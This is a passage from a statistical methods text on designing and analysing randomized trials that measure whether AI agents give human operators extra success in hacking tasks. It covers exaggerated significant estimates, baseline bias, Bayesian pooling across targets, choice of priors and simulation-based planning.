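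Calculating any of these figures requires a guess about the true effect, which has to come from outside the trial. Gelman and Carlin demonstrate this with a study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preference between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. Polls show that few people change their vote during a campaign, so Gelman and Carlin consider 2 points to be at the upper end of the plausible range. If the true difference is 2 points, the study had 6% power, an exaggeration ratio of 9.7 and a sign error rate of 24%. The guess is harder for hacking trials, because published trials give no estimate of the additive interaction. Researchers can at least limit the guess by using the fact that success rates cannot exceed 100%. With H at 20% and A at 40%, an interaction of 38 points would require teams to succeed 98% of the time.

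Researchers who plan the next trial from an exaggerated estimate make it too small, as with the medical pilot described earlier. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) points out that when the next trial finds nothing, people conclude that the first result failed to replicate, although the real problem was the inflated estimate. In the running example, researchers who believed the 38-point estimate would recruit 21 operators per arm instead of 291, which would give them 12% power instead of 80%.

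Dividing the 38-point estimate by the exaggeration ratio of 3.8 would not correct it, because the resulting 10 points is just the true effect that was assumed when calculating the ratio.

### Choosing among targets, outcomes and skill groups

Most trials can produce dozens of estimates rather than one, because researchers can analyse each target, skill group and outcome (flags captured, steps completed, time taken) separately.

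Smaller subsets of the data give noisier estimates. Suppose each arm has 15 operators, about half of them novices, who all attack three targets, and the true interaction is 10 points for every operator on every target. The table treats all attempts as independent and A as known.

| Analysis | Standard error | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Sign error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All operators, all three targets | 9.1 | 20% | 23 points | 0.6% |
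| All operators, one target | 15.7 | 10% | 38 points | 5% |
| One skill group, one target | 22.2 | 7% | 53 points | 11% |

The last row covers six possible analyses. Each is unlikely to reach significance, but at least one does in about 37% of trials. A researcher who searches through all six will therefore find a significant interaction nearly twice as often as one who analyses all the data together, but the estimate will be more than twice as exaggerated and will have the wrong sign about one time in nine. A second outcome adds six more analyses, but their results are correlated with the first six because attackers who complete more steps also tend to capture more flags.

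Selection distorts results even when nobody tests for significance. If researchers highlight whichever of the three targets shows the largest interaction, their estimate averages 23 points, although the true value is 10 on each. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that the best of several noisy model scores is, on average, higher than a typical one.

None of this requires dishonesty. Researchers may have good reasons to drop a target after the trial, such as finding that it was too easy. In the earlier example with an easy, a medium and a hard target, dropping the easy one raised the average interaction from +10 to +45 points. Dropping a target is harmful when the choice depends on how the trial came out, which researchers can prevent by fixing a rule in advance, such as excluding any target that the agent solves in more than 95% of pilot runs.

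### Significant for novices, not for experts

Basque and colleagues concluded that a model narrows the gap in expertise because its effect was significant for novices but not for experts. This kind of comparison is very unreliable. Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, reports seeing this mistake within a couple of weeks in a talk by a leading political scientist and in a psychologist's paper. He and Hal Stern then wrote *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) about it.

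In their example, the two estimates are 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. If these were percentage points of uplift for novices and experts, only the novice uplift would be significant. But the difference between them is 15 points with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so it is only about one standard error from zero.

Two experiments can produce very different p-values even when their results don't differ significantly. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p = 0.2, which almost nobody would take seriously, with p = 0.005, which many researchers consider very strong evidence. The two estimates are 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero. If the experiments are identical, the estimates differ by 1.53 standard errors. The standard error of that difference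 is 1.41 times that of either estimate, so the p-value for the difference is about 0.28.

Comparing the significance of each group's result, instead of testing the difference between groups, often produces false findings. If an agent helps both groups equally and each group's test has 50% power, a quarter of trials will show a significant uplift only for novices, and another quarter only for experts. A proper test of the difference would falsely find one in 5% of trials.

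In hacking trials the error also tends to go in one direction, because experts are scarce. Suppose a trial has 40 novices and 10 experts, half of each group gets the agent, and the agent raises everyone's success rate by 30 percentage points. If a single attempt has a variance of 0.2, the standard error of the uplift is 14 points for novices and 28 points for experts.

| Result when the true uplift is 30 points in both groups | Share of trials |
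|---|---|
| Significant for novices only | 46% |
| Significant for experts only | 8% |
| Significant for both | 10% |
| Significant for neither | 35% |

Nearly half of these trials would suggest that agents mainly help beginners, only because the researchers recruited more beginners. The right estimate is the skill contrast, which has a standard error of about 32 points. It would have to exceed 62 points to be significant, so the trial can't settle the question.

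The same fallacy can affect the comparison of a team with its members. If a team is significantly better than humans alone but not significantly better than the agent alone, it doesn't follow that the agent outperforms humans, because the agent may have had fewer runs.

### Why the better baseline looks too good

The estimated gain over the better of the two alone, T − max(H, A), has a separate bias that makes synergy look smaller. Researchers don't know whether the human or the agent is really better, so they subtract the larger of the two observed success rates. That rate may be larger partly by chance, so on average it overstates the true success rate of the better one.

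*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies this problem in online experiments where a company picks the version of a product that performed best, and the bias makes that winner look better than it is. In a human-agent trial, the winner is the baseline that researchers subtract from T, so the same bias makes the team look worse.

When H and A are truly equal and the two estimates are independent and normal, the larger one exceeds the true rate on average by

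√[(variance of H's estimate + variance of A's estimate) / 2π]

With H = A = 40% and 15 independent attempts in each condition, each variance is 0.24/15 = 0.016. The bias from comparing the team with whichever member scored higher is √(0.032/6.28) = 0.071, or about 7 points. A team that truly succeeds 50% of the time beats both members by 10 points, but its estimated gain averages only about 3 points. In about 43% of such trials, the team would appear to do worse than at least one of its members. Comparing the team with the agent alone would give a negative estimate in 29% of trials.

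| True H | True A | Independent attempts | Average understatement of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 15 human, 15 agent | 7 points |
| 40% | 40% | 15 human, A known exactly | 5 points |
| 40% | 40% | 60 human, 60 agent | 4 points |
| 30% | 40% | 15 human, 15 agent | 3 points |
| 20% | 40% | 15 human, 15 agent | 1 point |

Running the agent thousands of times removes only part of the bias, because the human rate is still noisy and can exceed the agent's by luck. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) points out that the bias is particularly large when the true averages are nearly equal, so here it is largest when human and agent are evenly matched.

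*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is an automated meta-analysis of 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the only 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, the combination fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the better of the person or the AI alone. If H and A were always equal and every group had 50 people or runs, the larger-baseline bias would be about 0.08 standard deviations. Groups would have to be as small as two or three for the bias to produce the whole shortfall. The bias probably makes the average shortfall look somewhat worse than it is, but it can't account for most of it.

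Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the baseline before the trial. If pilot runs suggest that the agent is better than people, they can commit to estimating T − A. That estimate is unbiased, but it answers the intended question only if the agent really is better. Researchers can also use cross-fitting, where they use one half of the data to pick the higher baseline and the other half to estimate its success rate, then swap the halves and repeat. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, cross-fitting reduced the bias best when the two options were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when they were far apart. Corrections also tend to make estimates noisier, which is a serious problem in a trial with only 15 operators per arm.

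### The objection that a small trial is a harder test

An estimated interaction must reach 31 points to be significant with 15 operators per arm, but only 7 points with 291. Gelman and Carlin call it a common misconception that an interaction must be real if it passes the higher threshold in a small trial.

The threshold for significance is higher in points in the small trial, but it is the same number of standard errors in both, so 5% of trials of either size would give a significant result if there were no interaction. With a true interaction of 10 points, about 10% of small trials and 80% of large ones would. A significant result is therefore only twice as likely with a 10-point interaction as with none in the small trial, but 16 times as likely in the large one. Someone who initially considered the two possibilities equally likely should be about 66% confident that the interaction exists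 after a significant result in the small trial, and 94% confident after one in the large trial.

The objection is partly right about direction. In the running example, 95% of significant estimates have the correct sign, compared with 74% of all estimates. *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026) defends significance tests by arguing that researchers often don't know an effect's direction beforehand and can learn it from a test. But the 95% depends on the assumed effect of 10 points, and researchers can learn little about the effect's size from a correct sign.

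Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, goes further and calls the idea of a sign error conceptually incoherent, arguing that it adds nothing to existing error rates. A planned two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result in the wrong direction in at most 2.5% of all trials, however small they are, and in 0.5% of trials in the running example. The 5% calculated earlier is the share of significant results in that example that have the wrong sign. Someone planning a trial can reasonably care about the 0.5%, but the 5% matters more to someone reading a literature that leaves out non-significant results, because they see only the significant ones.

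*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, by Lakens and several colleagues, recommends other tools. One is the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that could be significant in a given design, which is 31 points here. Unlike the exaggeration ratio, it requires no guess about the true effect. Researchers who consider 10 points important can use it to see, before they recruit anyone, that an estimate of 10 points could not be significant. In a reply printed under Lakens's post, Gelman says he rarely uses Type S and Type M errors in his own analyses because he rarely selects results by significance, but he still recommends a design analysis before nearly any study. The two sides disagree much more about terminology and tools than about small trials, since neither would take the 38 points at face value.

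### What reporting every estimate repairs

If research groups published every estimate with its interval, significant or not, the exaggeration would disappear from the average. Twenty trials with 15 operators per arm, all estimating the same 10-point interaction, would together be about as precise as one trial with 300 per arm. If groups published only significant estimates, the average would settle at about +35 points, and each new trial would make that wrong figure look more certain.

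Research on human-AI teams shows signs of this problem. In a meta-analysis of only peer-reviewed work, Vaccaro and colleagues found a lopsided pattern in the comparisons of people with and without AI. They say it could mean that small studies report systematically different effects from large ones, as would happen if small studies with weak results went unpublished.

Full reporting doesn't make any single trial more precise. A trial that estimates the interaction at 38 points has an interval from about +7 to +69, and a reader who remembers only the 38 is off by 28 points. Even if a trial reports estimates for all six combinations of target and skill group, a journalist or a minister may quote only the largest estimate. A Bayesian analysis can shrink noisy estimates towards zero before anyone selects among them, although *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns that badly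 chosen prior assumptions can leave the exaggeration in place or increase it.

If researchers publish only the gain, the larger-baseline bias remains even when they report every trial. Each trial with H = A = 40% and 15 attempts per condition understates the gain by 7 points on average, so the average of a hundred such trials does too. Researchers can prevent this by publishing H, A and T separately with their standard errors. A later analyst can then average H and A over all comparable trials before deciding which is larger, which makes the result depend much less on luck.

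## Bayesian pooling across targets

A trial with four targets gives four noisy estimates of the interaction. Reporting them separately invites readers to pick out the largest, but reporting only the average lets them assume that the interaction is much the same on every target. **Partial pooling** is a compromise that moves each target's estimate towards the average of all targets, and moves it further when that target's own data are noisier.

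The usual tool for pooling across targets is a Bayesian hierarchical model. Before the trial, a Bayesian analysis assigns each unknown quantity a **prior**, a probability distribution over its possible values. The data update the prior to a **posterior**. The middle 95% of the posterior is a 95% credible interval, and if the model and the prior are right, the quantity has a 95% probability of lying inside it. The model is hierarchical because it treats the targets' effects as draws from a shared distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution along with the other unknowns.

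### The model line by line

For a single attempt on a target, the model has five lines.

1. **success ~ Bernoulli(p).** The attempt succeeds with probability p, like the toss of a biased coin.
2. **log(p / (1 − p)) = α[condition] + skill[operator] + ease[target] + γ[target, condition].** The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when p is 50%, −1.39 when p is 20% and +0.85 when p is 70%. Log-odds can take any value, so the terms on the right can add up to anything without pushing p below 0% or above 100%. The three values of α set the general level for humans alone, the agent alone and teams. Agent-alone runs have no skill term.
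3. **skill[operator] ~ Normal(0, σ_skill).** Operators differ from the average by amounts that follow a bell curve. All attempts by one person share the same skill term, so the model doesn't treat them as independent.
4. **ease[target] ~ Normal(0, σ_ease).** Targets differ in how easy they are for everyone.
5. **γ[target, condition] ~ Normal(0, σ_γ).** This is the target-specific interaction. It lets teams do unusually well on one target and the agent do unusually badly on another. All the values of γ come from one distribution, so the results on three targets carry some information about the fourth.

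*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software that AISI has published for models of this kind. Its examples test AI systems without human operators, so a hacking trial would have to add the skill term. The hierarchical structure matters when some targets have far more data than others. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Averaging all the answers gives 78%, because most of them are about reasoning, while the hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two subjects. Similarly, in a trial with a thousand agent runs on a cheap challenge and ten on a cyber range, a simple average would mostly reflect the cheap challenge.

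Bell curves fit poorly when a target is either always solved or never solved. UK AISI's *HiBayES* summary describes a benchmark for AI agents on which models always solved some tasks and never solved others. A statistical model that allows success rates to cluster near 0% and 100% fitted those results better than the standard one. Hacking targets with success rates near 0% or 100% probably need the same change.

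### From log-odds back to percentage points

The model has no log-odds version of T − H − A. One of the four cells in the interaction formula is a target that nobody attacks. Its success rate is zero, and the log-odds of zero is minus infinity, so the formula has no finite value on the log-odds scale. Researchers must therefore convert the results to success rates before they subtract.

The order of the steps matters. In the next table, the average target has the same rates as the running example, and γ is zero for every target, so the targets differ only in how easy they are.

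| Target | H | A | T | T − H − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One log-odds unit harder | 8.4% | 19.7% | 46.2% | +18.1 |
| Average | 20% | 40% | 70% | +10 |
| One log-odds unit easier | 40.5% | 64.4% | 86.4% | −18.5 |

The additive interaction ranges from +18 to −19 points across the three targets, even though teamwork is the same on each. Its mean is +3 points, whereas converting only the average target would give +10. The same holds for operators of different skill.

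Fitting software returns several thousand draws from the posterior, each a set of plausible values for every term. For each draw, researchers calculate H, A and T on every target, averaged over the range of operator skill. They then calculate T − H − A for each target and average it over targets. The middle 95% of these averages is the 95% credible interval.

### How far each target moves

Fitting the full model needs software, but a simplified version in percentage points shows what pooling does. Suppose about six operators per arm attack four targets, and the agent runs often enough to make A nearly exact. The raw interactions are +45 points on a web application, +20 on a file server, −5 on a mail server and −20 on an industrial controller, each with a standard error s of 25 points. Suppose also that the true interactions vary between targets around an average μ, with a standard deviation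 τ of 15 points.

1. The raw estimate for a target is its true interaction plus an error with variance s². Its precision, which is the weight it deserves as evidence, is 1/s².
2. The distribution of targets also carries information, because it puts the true interaction near μ, give or take τ. The precision of that information is 1/τ².
3. The best estimate weights the two by their precision: (raw/s² + μ/τ²) / (1/s² + 1/τ²).
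4. Multiplying the top and bottom by s²τ² gives

**pooled estimate = μ + w × (raw estimate − μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²)**

Here w is 225/(225 + 625), or 0.26, so each target's estimate keeps about a quarter of its distance from the average. The best estimate of μ is the average of the four raw interactions, which is 10 points.

| Target | Raw estimate | Raw 95% interval | Pooled estimate | Pooled 95% interval |
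|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web application | +45 | −4 to +94 | +19 | −14 to +52 |
| File server | +20 | −29 to +69 | +13 | −20 to +45 |
| Mail server | −5 | −54 to +44 | +6 | −27 to +39 |
| Industrial controller | −20 | −69 to +29 | +2 | −31 to +35 |

The pooled intervals are a third narrower than the raw ones, and they account for the uncertainty in μ. A reader who picks out the web application sees an estimate of +19 instead of +45.

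Pooling doesn't improve the estimate of the average interaction, which is 10 points before and after, with a standard error of √((225 + 625)/4), or about 15 points, and an interval from −19 to +39. Even with unlimited operators, the variation between four targets would leave a standard error of 7.5 points, so an average of 10 would not be significant. The interval for a fifth, untested target is wider, from −31 to +51. Pooling makes the estimates for individual targets more stable, but it can't show that the interaction is generally positive.

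The pooled intervals overlap almost completely, but that doesn't show that the four targets are alike. Luettgau and colleagues propose treating two quantities as equivalent when one's credible interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is unsafe in a small trial. If an agent succeeds in 400 of 1,000 runs on a target, its interval is about 37% to 43%. If 6 of 15 human operators succeed, their interval is roughly 16% to 68%, which contains the agent's. Human and agent would then count as equivalent, even though the true human rate could easily be 20% or 60%. The equivalence test described earlier is a sounder check.

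### When the same operators attack every target

The calculation above treats the four errors as independent, but the same operators usually attack all the targets. If the team arm happens to include unusually skilled people, all four interaction estimates will be too high. With the operator and residual variances assumed earlier, the correlation between the errors is about 0.3.

Errors that all four targets share stay in the average, so its standard error rises from 15 to 19 points. These errors cancel when researchers compare one target with another, so the differences between targets are more reliable than they looked. The weight w rises to 0.34, and the pooled estimates become +22, +13, +5 and 0.

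A model with a skill term for each operator makes both adjustments automatically. Researchers who estimate one interaction per target and then pool the four estimates have to supply the correlation themselves, or they will overstate their certainty about the average.

### Pooling across five laboratory tasks

The closest precedent with human participants is a biology trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five laboratory tasks that together represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Only 4 of 77 participants with language models and 5 of 76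 without them did so.

With so few completions, the researchers combined the evidence from all five tasks in a Bayesian model that they chose after the trial. They expressed the effect as T/H, the ratio of the two success rates. The raw ratios for individual tasks ranged from 0.85 to 1.58. For a new task of the same kind, the model estimated a ratio of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that the true ratio exceeds 1.

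Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Adding a term for each participant's skill improved the score by about 54 units, from −362.7 to −309.0. Partial pooling across tasks improved it by less than 2 units over separate effects for each task. Accounting for differences between people therefore mattered much more than the choice of how to combine tasks. The skill term may matter just as much in a hacking trial where each operator attacks several targets.

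The model also changed the direction of the main result. The raw ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, slightly against the language models, while the model's estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This change is reasonable because the raw ratio comes from nine people, while the model uses everyone's results on each task. However, it also means the positive estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

The upper limit of 2.62, which Hong and colleagues present as likely ruling out larger effects on a typical task, calls for caution for a related reason. A forecast for a new task depends on how much effects vary between tasks, and five tasks are too few to estimate that well. The tasks were also linked, because participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. The trial had no agent-alone condition, so it is a precedent for pooling uplift but does not estimate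 T − H − A.

### Priors for the variation between a few targets

The worked example assumed that τ is 15 points, but a real trial has to estimate it. The four raw interactions have a standard deviation of 29 points, and sampling error alone would produce about 25, so the data fit a τ of 15 well. However, a conventional 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 104 points. At 0, all four targets would have the same interaction, and at 104, pooling would hardly change the raw estimates. How far the estimates shrink therefore depends largely on the prior for τ.

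In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (2006), Gelman found that a uniform prior on τ, which treats all values as equally likely, works poorly when there are only a few groups (here, targets) because it leaves too much probability on implausibly large values. With q targets, the likelihood falls as 1/τ^(q−1) when τ is large. With two targets that is 1/τ, which is too slow for the probabilities to add up to 100%, so the posterior doesn't exist. With three targets the posterior exists but has a very long tail, and with six the tail fades quickly.

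He recommended a half-Cauchy prior for such cases. It is highest at zero, puts half of its probability below a scale the researcher sets, and declines slowly enough that strong data can outweigh it. He also warned against the inverse-gamma prior, then a common default, because its supposedly harmless settings can strongly affect the result when τ may be close to zero.

The next table shows the results for the four targets under several assumptions. A half-normal prior (half a bell curve) with a scale of 10 gives a 95% probability that τ is below 20 points.

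| Assumption about τ | Web application | File server | Mail server | Industrial controller | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal prior, scale 10 | +14 | +11 | +8 | +7 | −16 to +36 |
| Exactly 15 | +19 | +13 | +6 | +2 | −19 to +39 |
| Half-Cauchy prior, scale 25 | +21 | +13 | +5 | +1 | −25 to +45 |
| Exactly 30 | +31 | +16 | +1 | −8 | −28 to +48 |
| Uniform prior | +28 | +15 | +2 | −6 | −57 to +77 |

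The average is 10 points in every row, but its interval is more than twice as wide in the last row as in the first. The uniform prior still leaves a 27% probability that τ exceeds 50 points, compared with 5% under the half-Cauchy prior. The table includes the row for 30 points because the variances assumed earlier for difficulty and for target-by-condition deviations imply a τ of about that size. If τ is that large, a half-normal prior with a scale of 10 would be too narrow.

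Researchers should also be careful about copying a prior from another field. In their coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues gave the variation between subjects a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or only about 2.5 percentage points near a 50% success rate. The two subjects still ended up 37 points apart because thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior. Ten runs per target would be too few to do that. If the standard deviation between targets (τ) were 0.1, the estimate for a target with ten runs and a success rate near 50% would keep only about 2% of its distance from the average, so an easy target and a nearly impossible one would look almost the same.

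### Priors that pull the interaction towards zero

A prior on τ controls how far each target's estimate moves towards the average, while a prior on μ moves the average itself. Medical statisticians have long used such priors because they expect large interactions to be rare. In *Bayesian subset analysis* (1991), Dixon and Simon treated the differences in a treatment's effect between groups of patients as draws from a distribution centred on zero. Each group's estimate then moves towards the treatment's overall effect. Simon and Freedman applied the idea to trials of two treatments in *Bayesian design and analysis of two × two factorial clinical trials* (1997). With their prior, researchers don't have to choose between assuming that the treatments don't interact and estimating the interaction as if any size were equally plausible.

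In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues tested whether prior biology experience changed the benefit of language models on the cell-growing task. For each extra standard deviation of experience, the odds ratio for that benefit was multiplied by an estimated 0.68, with an interval from 0.34 to 1.36. This is weak evidence that less experienced people gained more. Suppose a researcher was 95% sure beforehand that this factor lay between one half and two. On the log scale, that prior is as precise as the data, so the estimate moves halfway to no effect, from 0.68 to 0.82, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.35.

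Zero is a less natural centre for the prior on the additive interaction. In medicine, an interaction of zero means that each treatment works the same with or without the other. In the running example, the interaction would be −8 points if the human and the agent attacked independently. It would be −20 points if the human only passed on the agent's output, because T would equal A. Someone who doubts that people add anything to agents should therefore centre the prior on −20.

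The next table shows what each prior does to the four-target example if τ is 15.

| Prior for the average interaction | Estimated average | 95% interval | Probability that it is positive | Web application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (no preference) | +10 | −19 to +39 | 75% | +19 |
| Centre 0, standard deviation 20 | +7 | −17 to +30 | 71% | +17 |
| Centre 0, standard deviation 10 | +3 | −13 to +19 | 65% | +14 |
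| Centre −20, standard deviation 20 | 0 | −23 to +23 | 49% | +12 |

A researcher with a flat prior would consider a positive interaction three times as likely as a negative one, while a researcher who expects people to add nothing would consider the two equally likely.

### What earlier studies of human-AI teams can supply

Since earlier hacking trials can't supply a prior for the additive interaction, the obvious substitute is the larger literature on human-AI teams. In the 54 experiments behind the average in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 meta-analysis, teams scored an average of 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the human or the AI alone (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Their 2024 meta-analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies, mostly of older kinds of AI, found an average shortfall of 0.23.

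The interval from −0.52 to −0.18 is for the average gain across experiments and is much too narrow to use as a prior for the next experiment. About 94% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. If the 54 experiments had equal weight, an interval of that width would imply that their true gains had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Roughly 28% of similar experiments would then have a true gain above zero.

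Much of the variation depends on whether the humans or the AI perform better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that combining them produced a gain of 0.46 standard deviations when the humans were better. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A prior for a hacking trial should therefore depend on whether the agent outperforms its operators on the chosen targets, which can change with each new model.

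The tasks differ as well. About 85% of the effects in the 2024 analysis came from decisions between fixed options, such as whether a review is fake, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's advice. An attack is open-ended and takes many steps, and the agent may make most of the decisions. In the few studies of open-ended creative work, the average gain was positive (0.19) but not significantly different from zero. The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that people or AI can't do at all on their own. That would exclude the targets that most worry security agencies, which are those that only a person and an agent together can break.

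The additive interaction equals the gain minus the smaller of H and A, so even a perfect estimate of the gain would not be enough to calculate it. Suppose the agent alone succeeds on 40% of attempts. A gain of −0.35 standard deviations is then about −17 percentage points, which puts the team at 23%. If H is 20%, the additive interaction is −37 points, and if H is 5%, it is −22. The conversion into points is also rough, because many experiments measure each person's average over dozens of questions, and these averages vary less than single attempts at a target.

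Researchers could still use the literature as a weak prior. For H = 20% and A = 40%, the prior would be centred on −37 points with a standard deviation of about 30. Applying it to the four targets would lower the estimated average from 10 points to about 1. Because the tasks differ so much, that result is better used as a caution against overoptimism than as the main analysis.

### Can pooling hide a dangerous target?

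Pooling reduced the estimated interaction for the web application from +45 to +19 points. If teams really have a 45-point advantage there, a security agency would want to know, but the pooled estimate understates it by 26 points.

Pooling reduces the typical error unless a target's true interaction is more than about 33 points from the average. For a target 15 points from the average, the raw estimate is typically off by 25 points and the pooled one by 13. If the interactions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, about 3% of targets are more than 33 points away. A target with a true interaction of +45 would be one of them, and its pooled estimate would be off by about 27 points, slightly more than the raw one. The objection is therefore correct about these rare targets, which may be the ones that matter most.

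Researchers can replace the bell curve with a distribution that has heavier tails, so that a target's estimate shrinks less when there is strong evidence that the target is unusual. They can also publish the raw estimates beside the pooled ones and report the probability that an interaction exceeds a level that would cause concern. For the web application, the pooled analysis gives a 26% probability of an interaction above 30 points, which may be enough to justify a second look even though the best estimate is only +19.

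Retesting a target reduces uncertainty about its effect better than any change to the model. If a larger retest of the web application gave +45 again, with a standard error of 10 points, its pooled estimate would rise to about +38. The estimated average over all four targets would also rise, from 10 to about 21, because the retested target would count for more. Retesting only the most alarming target can therefore raise the estimated average as well.

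Pooling also assumes that nobody had reason to expect a particular target to differ from the others. An industrial controller may run software that appears rarely in a language model's training data, while web applications appear often. Researchers who know this before the trial should add target type to the model or analyse the two types separately. If they exempt a target from pooling only after seeing a large estimate, they bring back the exaggeration that pooling was meant to remove.

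### Does the prior decide the answer?

In a trial with four targets and six operators per arm, the results depend partly on the choice of prior. Changing the prior moved the probability of a positive interaction from 49% to 75%, and the web application's estimate from +12 to +31.

Researchers who avoid Bayesian methods still make an assumption about τ. Reporting each target separately gives the same estimates as assuming that τ is infinite and the targets are unrelated. Applying one average to every target assumes that τ is zero. Both assumptions are more extreme than any prior in the tables, and researchers who make them rarely say so. Luettgau and colleagues defend priors on similar grounds, arguing that a written prior opens the researcher's assumptions to criticism.

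They also recommend checking a prior by simulating results from it before looking at the data, because priors on the log-odds scale can be misleading. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 looks vague, but it gives a 65% probability that the success rate is below 1% or above 99%. A standard deviation of 1, which Luettgau and colleagues used for overall performance, puts 95% of the probability between 12% and 88%. Those rates suit a question-and-answer benchmark but are too high for a cyber range that almost nobody completes.

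Hierarchical models can also make estimates more stable when data are scarce. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compared them with a method that resamples whole groups of observations. On a benchmark for AI agents, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, because a model that always returned its prior would also be perfectly stable.

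The prior matters less as a trial grows. If the average of 10 points had a standard error of 3.5 instead of 15, the four priors on the average interaction would give estimates between 8.9 and 10. In the small trial the estimates differ more, but all four intervals include zero, so a claim of synergy would be unsupported under any of the priors. Researchers can show this by preregistering one prior for the main analysis and reporting the results under several others.

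## Planning a trial on a fixed budget

The formulas so far assume that estimates are roughly normal and that variances are known. Neither assumption is safe with 15 operators per arm and three targets, so researchers should simulate a design before paying for it. They set the true interaction themselves, simulate the planned trial thousands of times, and count how often the analysis gets the right answer.

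### Simulating the trial before running it

For the additive interaction, the procedure looks like this:

```
set the average H, A and T, and the spread of skill, difficulty and deviations
set the operators per arm, targets, attempts per operator and agent runs
truth = T - H - A

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw a difficulty for each target
    draw a deviation for each target in each condition
    draw a skill for each operator
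    for every attempt and agent run:
        chance  = rate given condition, skill, difficulty and deviation
        success = 1 with that chance, otherwise 0
    fit the planned model
    save its estimate of T - H - A and the 95% interval

power          = share of intervals that exclude zero
interval width = average width of the intervals
exaggeration   = average size of significant estimates / size of truth
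sign error     = share of significant estimates with the wrong sign
```

Skill and difficulty should enter the simulation as log-odds, as in the hierarchical model. On that scale, if an average operator has a 20% chance on an average target, and operators and targets together vary with a standard deviation of 1.2 log-odds units, the success rate averaged over all operators and targets is about 25%. Researchers therefore have to adjust the starting values until the simulated averages match the H, A and T they intended, or the "truth" in the third line will be wrong.

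The simulation should draw new targets in each repetition if the claim is about targets in general, and reuse the same ones if it is about those targets only. It also needs many repetitions when power is low. At 10% power, 1,000 repetitions give about 100 significant results, so a sign error rate of 5% would be estimated from only about five results with the wrong sign. If each model fit takes 30 seconds, 10,000 fits take more than three days. Researchers can use a faster approximation for most repetitions and check it against a few hundred fits of the full model.

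An extra run with the true interaction set to zero (T = 60% in the running example) is a useful check on the planned model. About 5% of results should be significant, and a much higher figure means the model is wrong, for example because it ignores the variation between targets. A second extra run with the variances doubled is also worthwhile, because the variances are not well known.

### Where the assumed effect should come from

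A pilot is a poor source for the true interaction assumed in the simulation, even if researchers use its estimate regardless of the result. With 15 operators per arm, about a quarter of pilots would estimate the running example's 10-point interaction at 21 points or more. Researchers who relied on those estimates would plan for at most 69 operators per arm instead of 291, and their trial would have at most 28% power to detect the 10-point interaction.

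The assumed effect should instead be the smallest one that would change a decision. Vaccaro and colleagues call this the smallest effect size of safety concern. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations where a field has no benchmarks, which is roughly 13 to 17 percentage points at the running example's rates. This range is a fallback, so a security agency that would act on an effect of 10 points should plan for 10.

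Pilots still have other uses. The same guidelines recommend piloting the full protocol on people outside the main sample to check for floor and ceiling effects, test the randomisation software and the connection to the AI, and see whether participants understand the instructions. A pilot of a hacking trial can also show how many targets an operator gets through in a day, which matters for the budget.

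### Operators or targets

Suppose the variances are 0.05 for operators, 0.02 for target by condition and 0.15 for the residual, and each operator attacks three targets. The variance formula then gives the following standard errors for the uplift.

| Operators per arm | Targets | Operator term | Target term | Residual term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 0.0067 | 0.0133 | 0.0067 | 16.3 points |
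| 30 | 3 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 | 0.0033 | 14.1 points |
| 15 | 9 | 0.0067 | 0.0044 | 0.0067 | 13.3 points |
| 45 | 3 | 0.0022 | 0.0133 | 0.0022 | 13.3 points |

Spreading the original 15 operators over nine targets improves precision more than doubling the number of operators would, without making anyone work longer. Both arms must attack each target equally often so that differences in target difficulty cancel out. With only three targets, the trial would need three times as many operators to reach the same precision.

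Adding six targets improves precision as much as going from 15 to 45 operators per arm. At the rate in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, $2,000 per operator for about ten hours, the extra operators cost $120,000, so adding targets is cheaper if each one costs less than $20,000.

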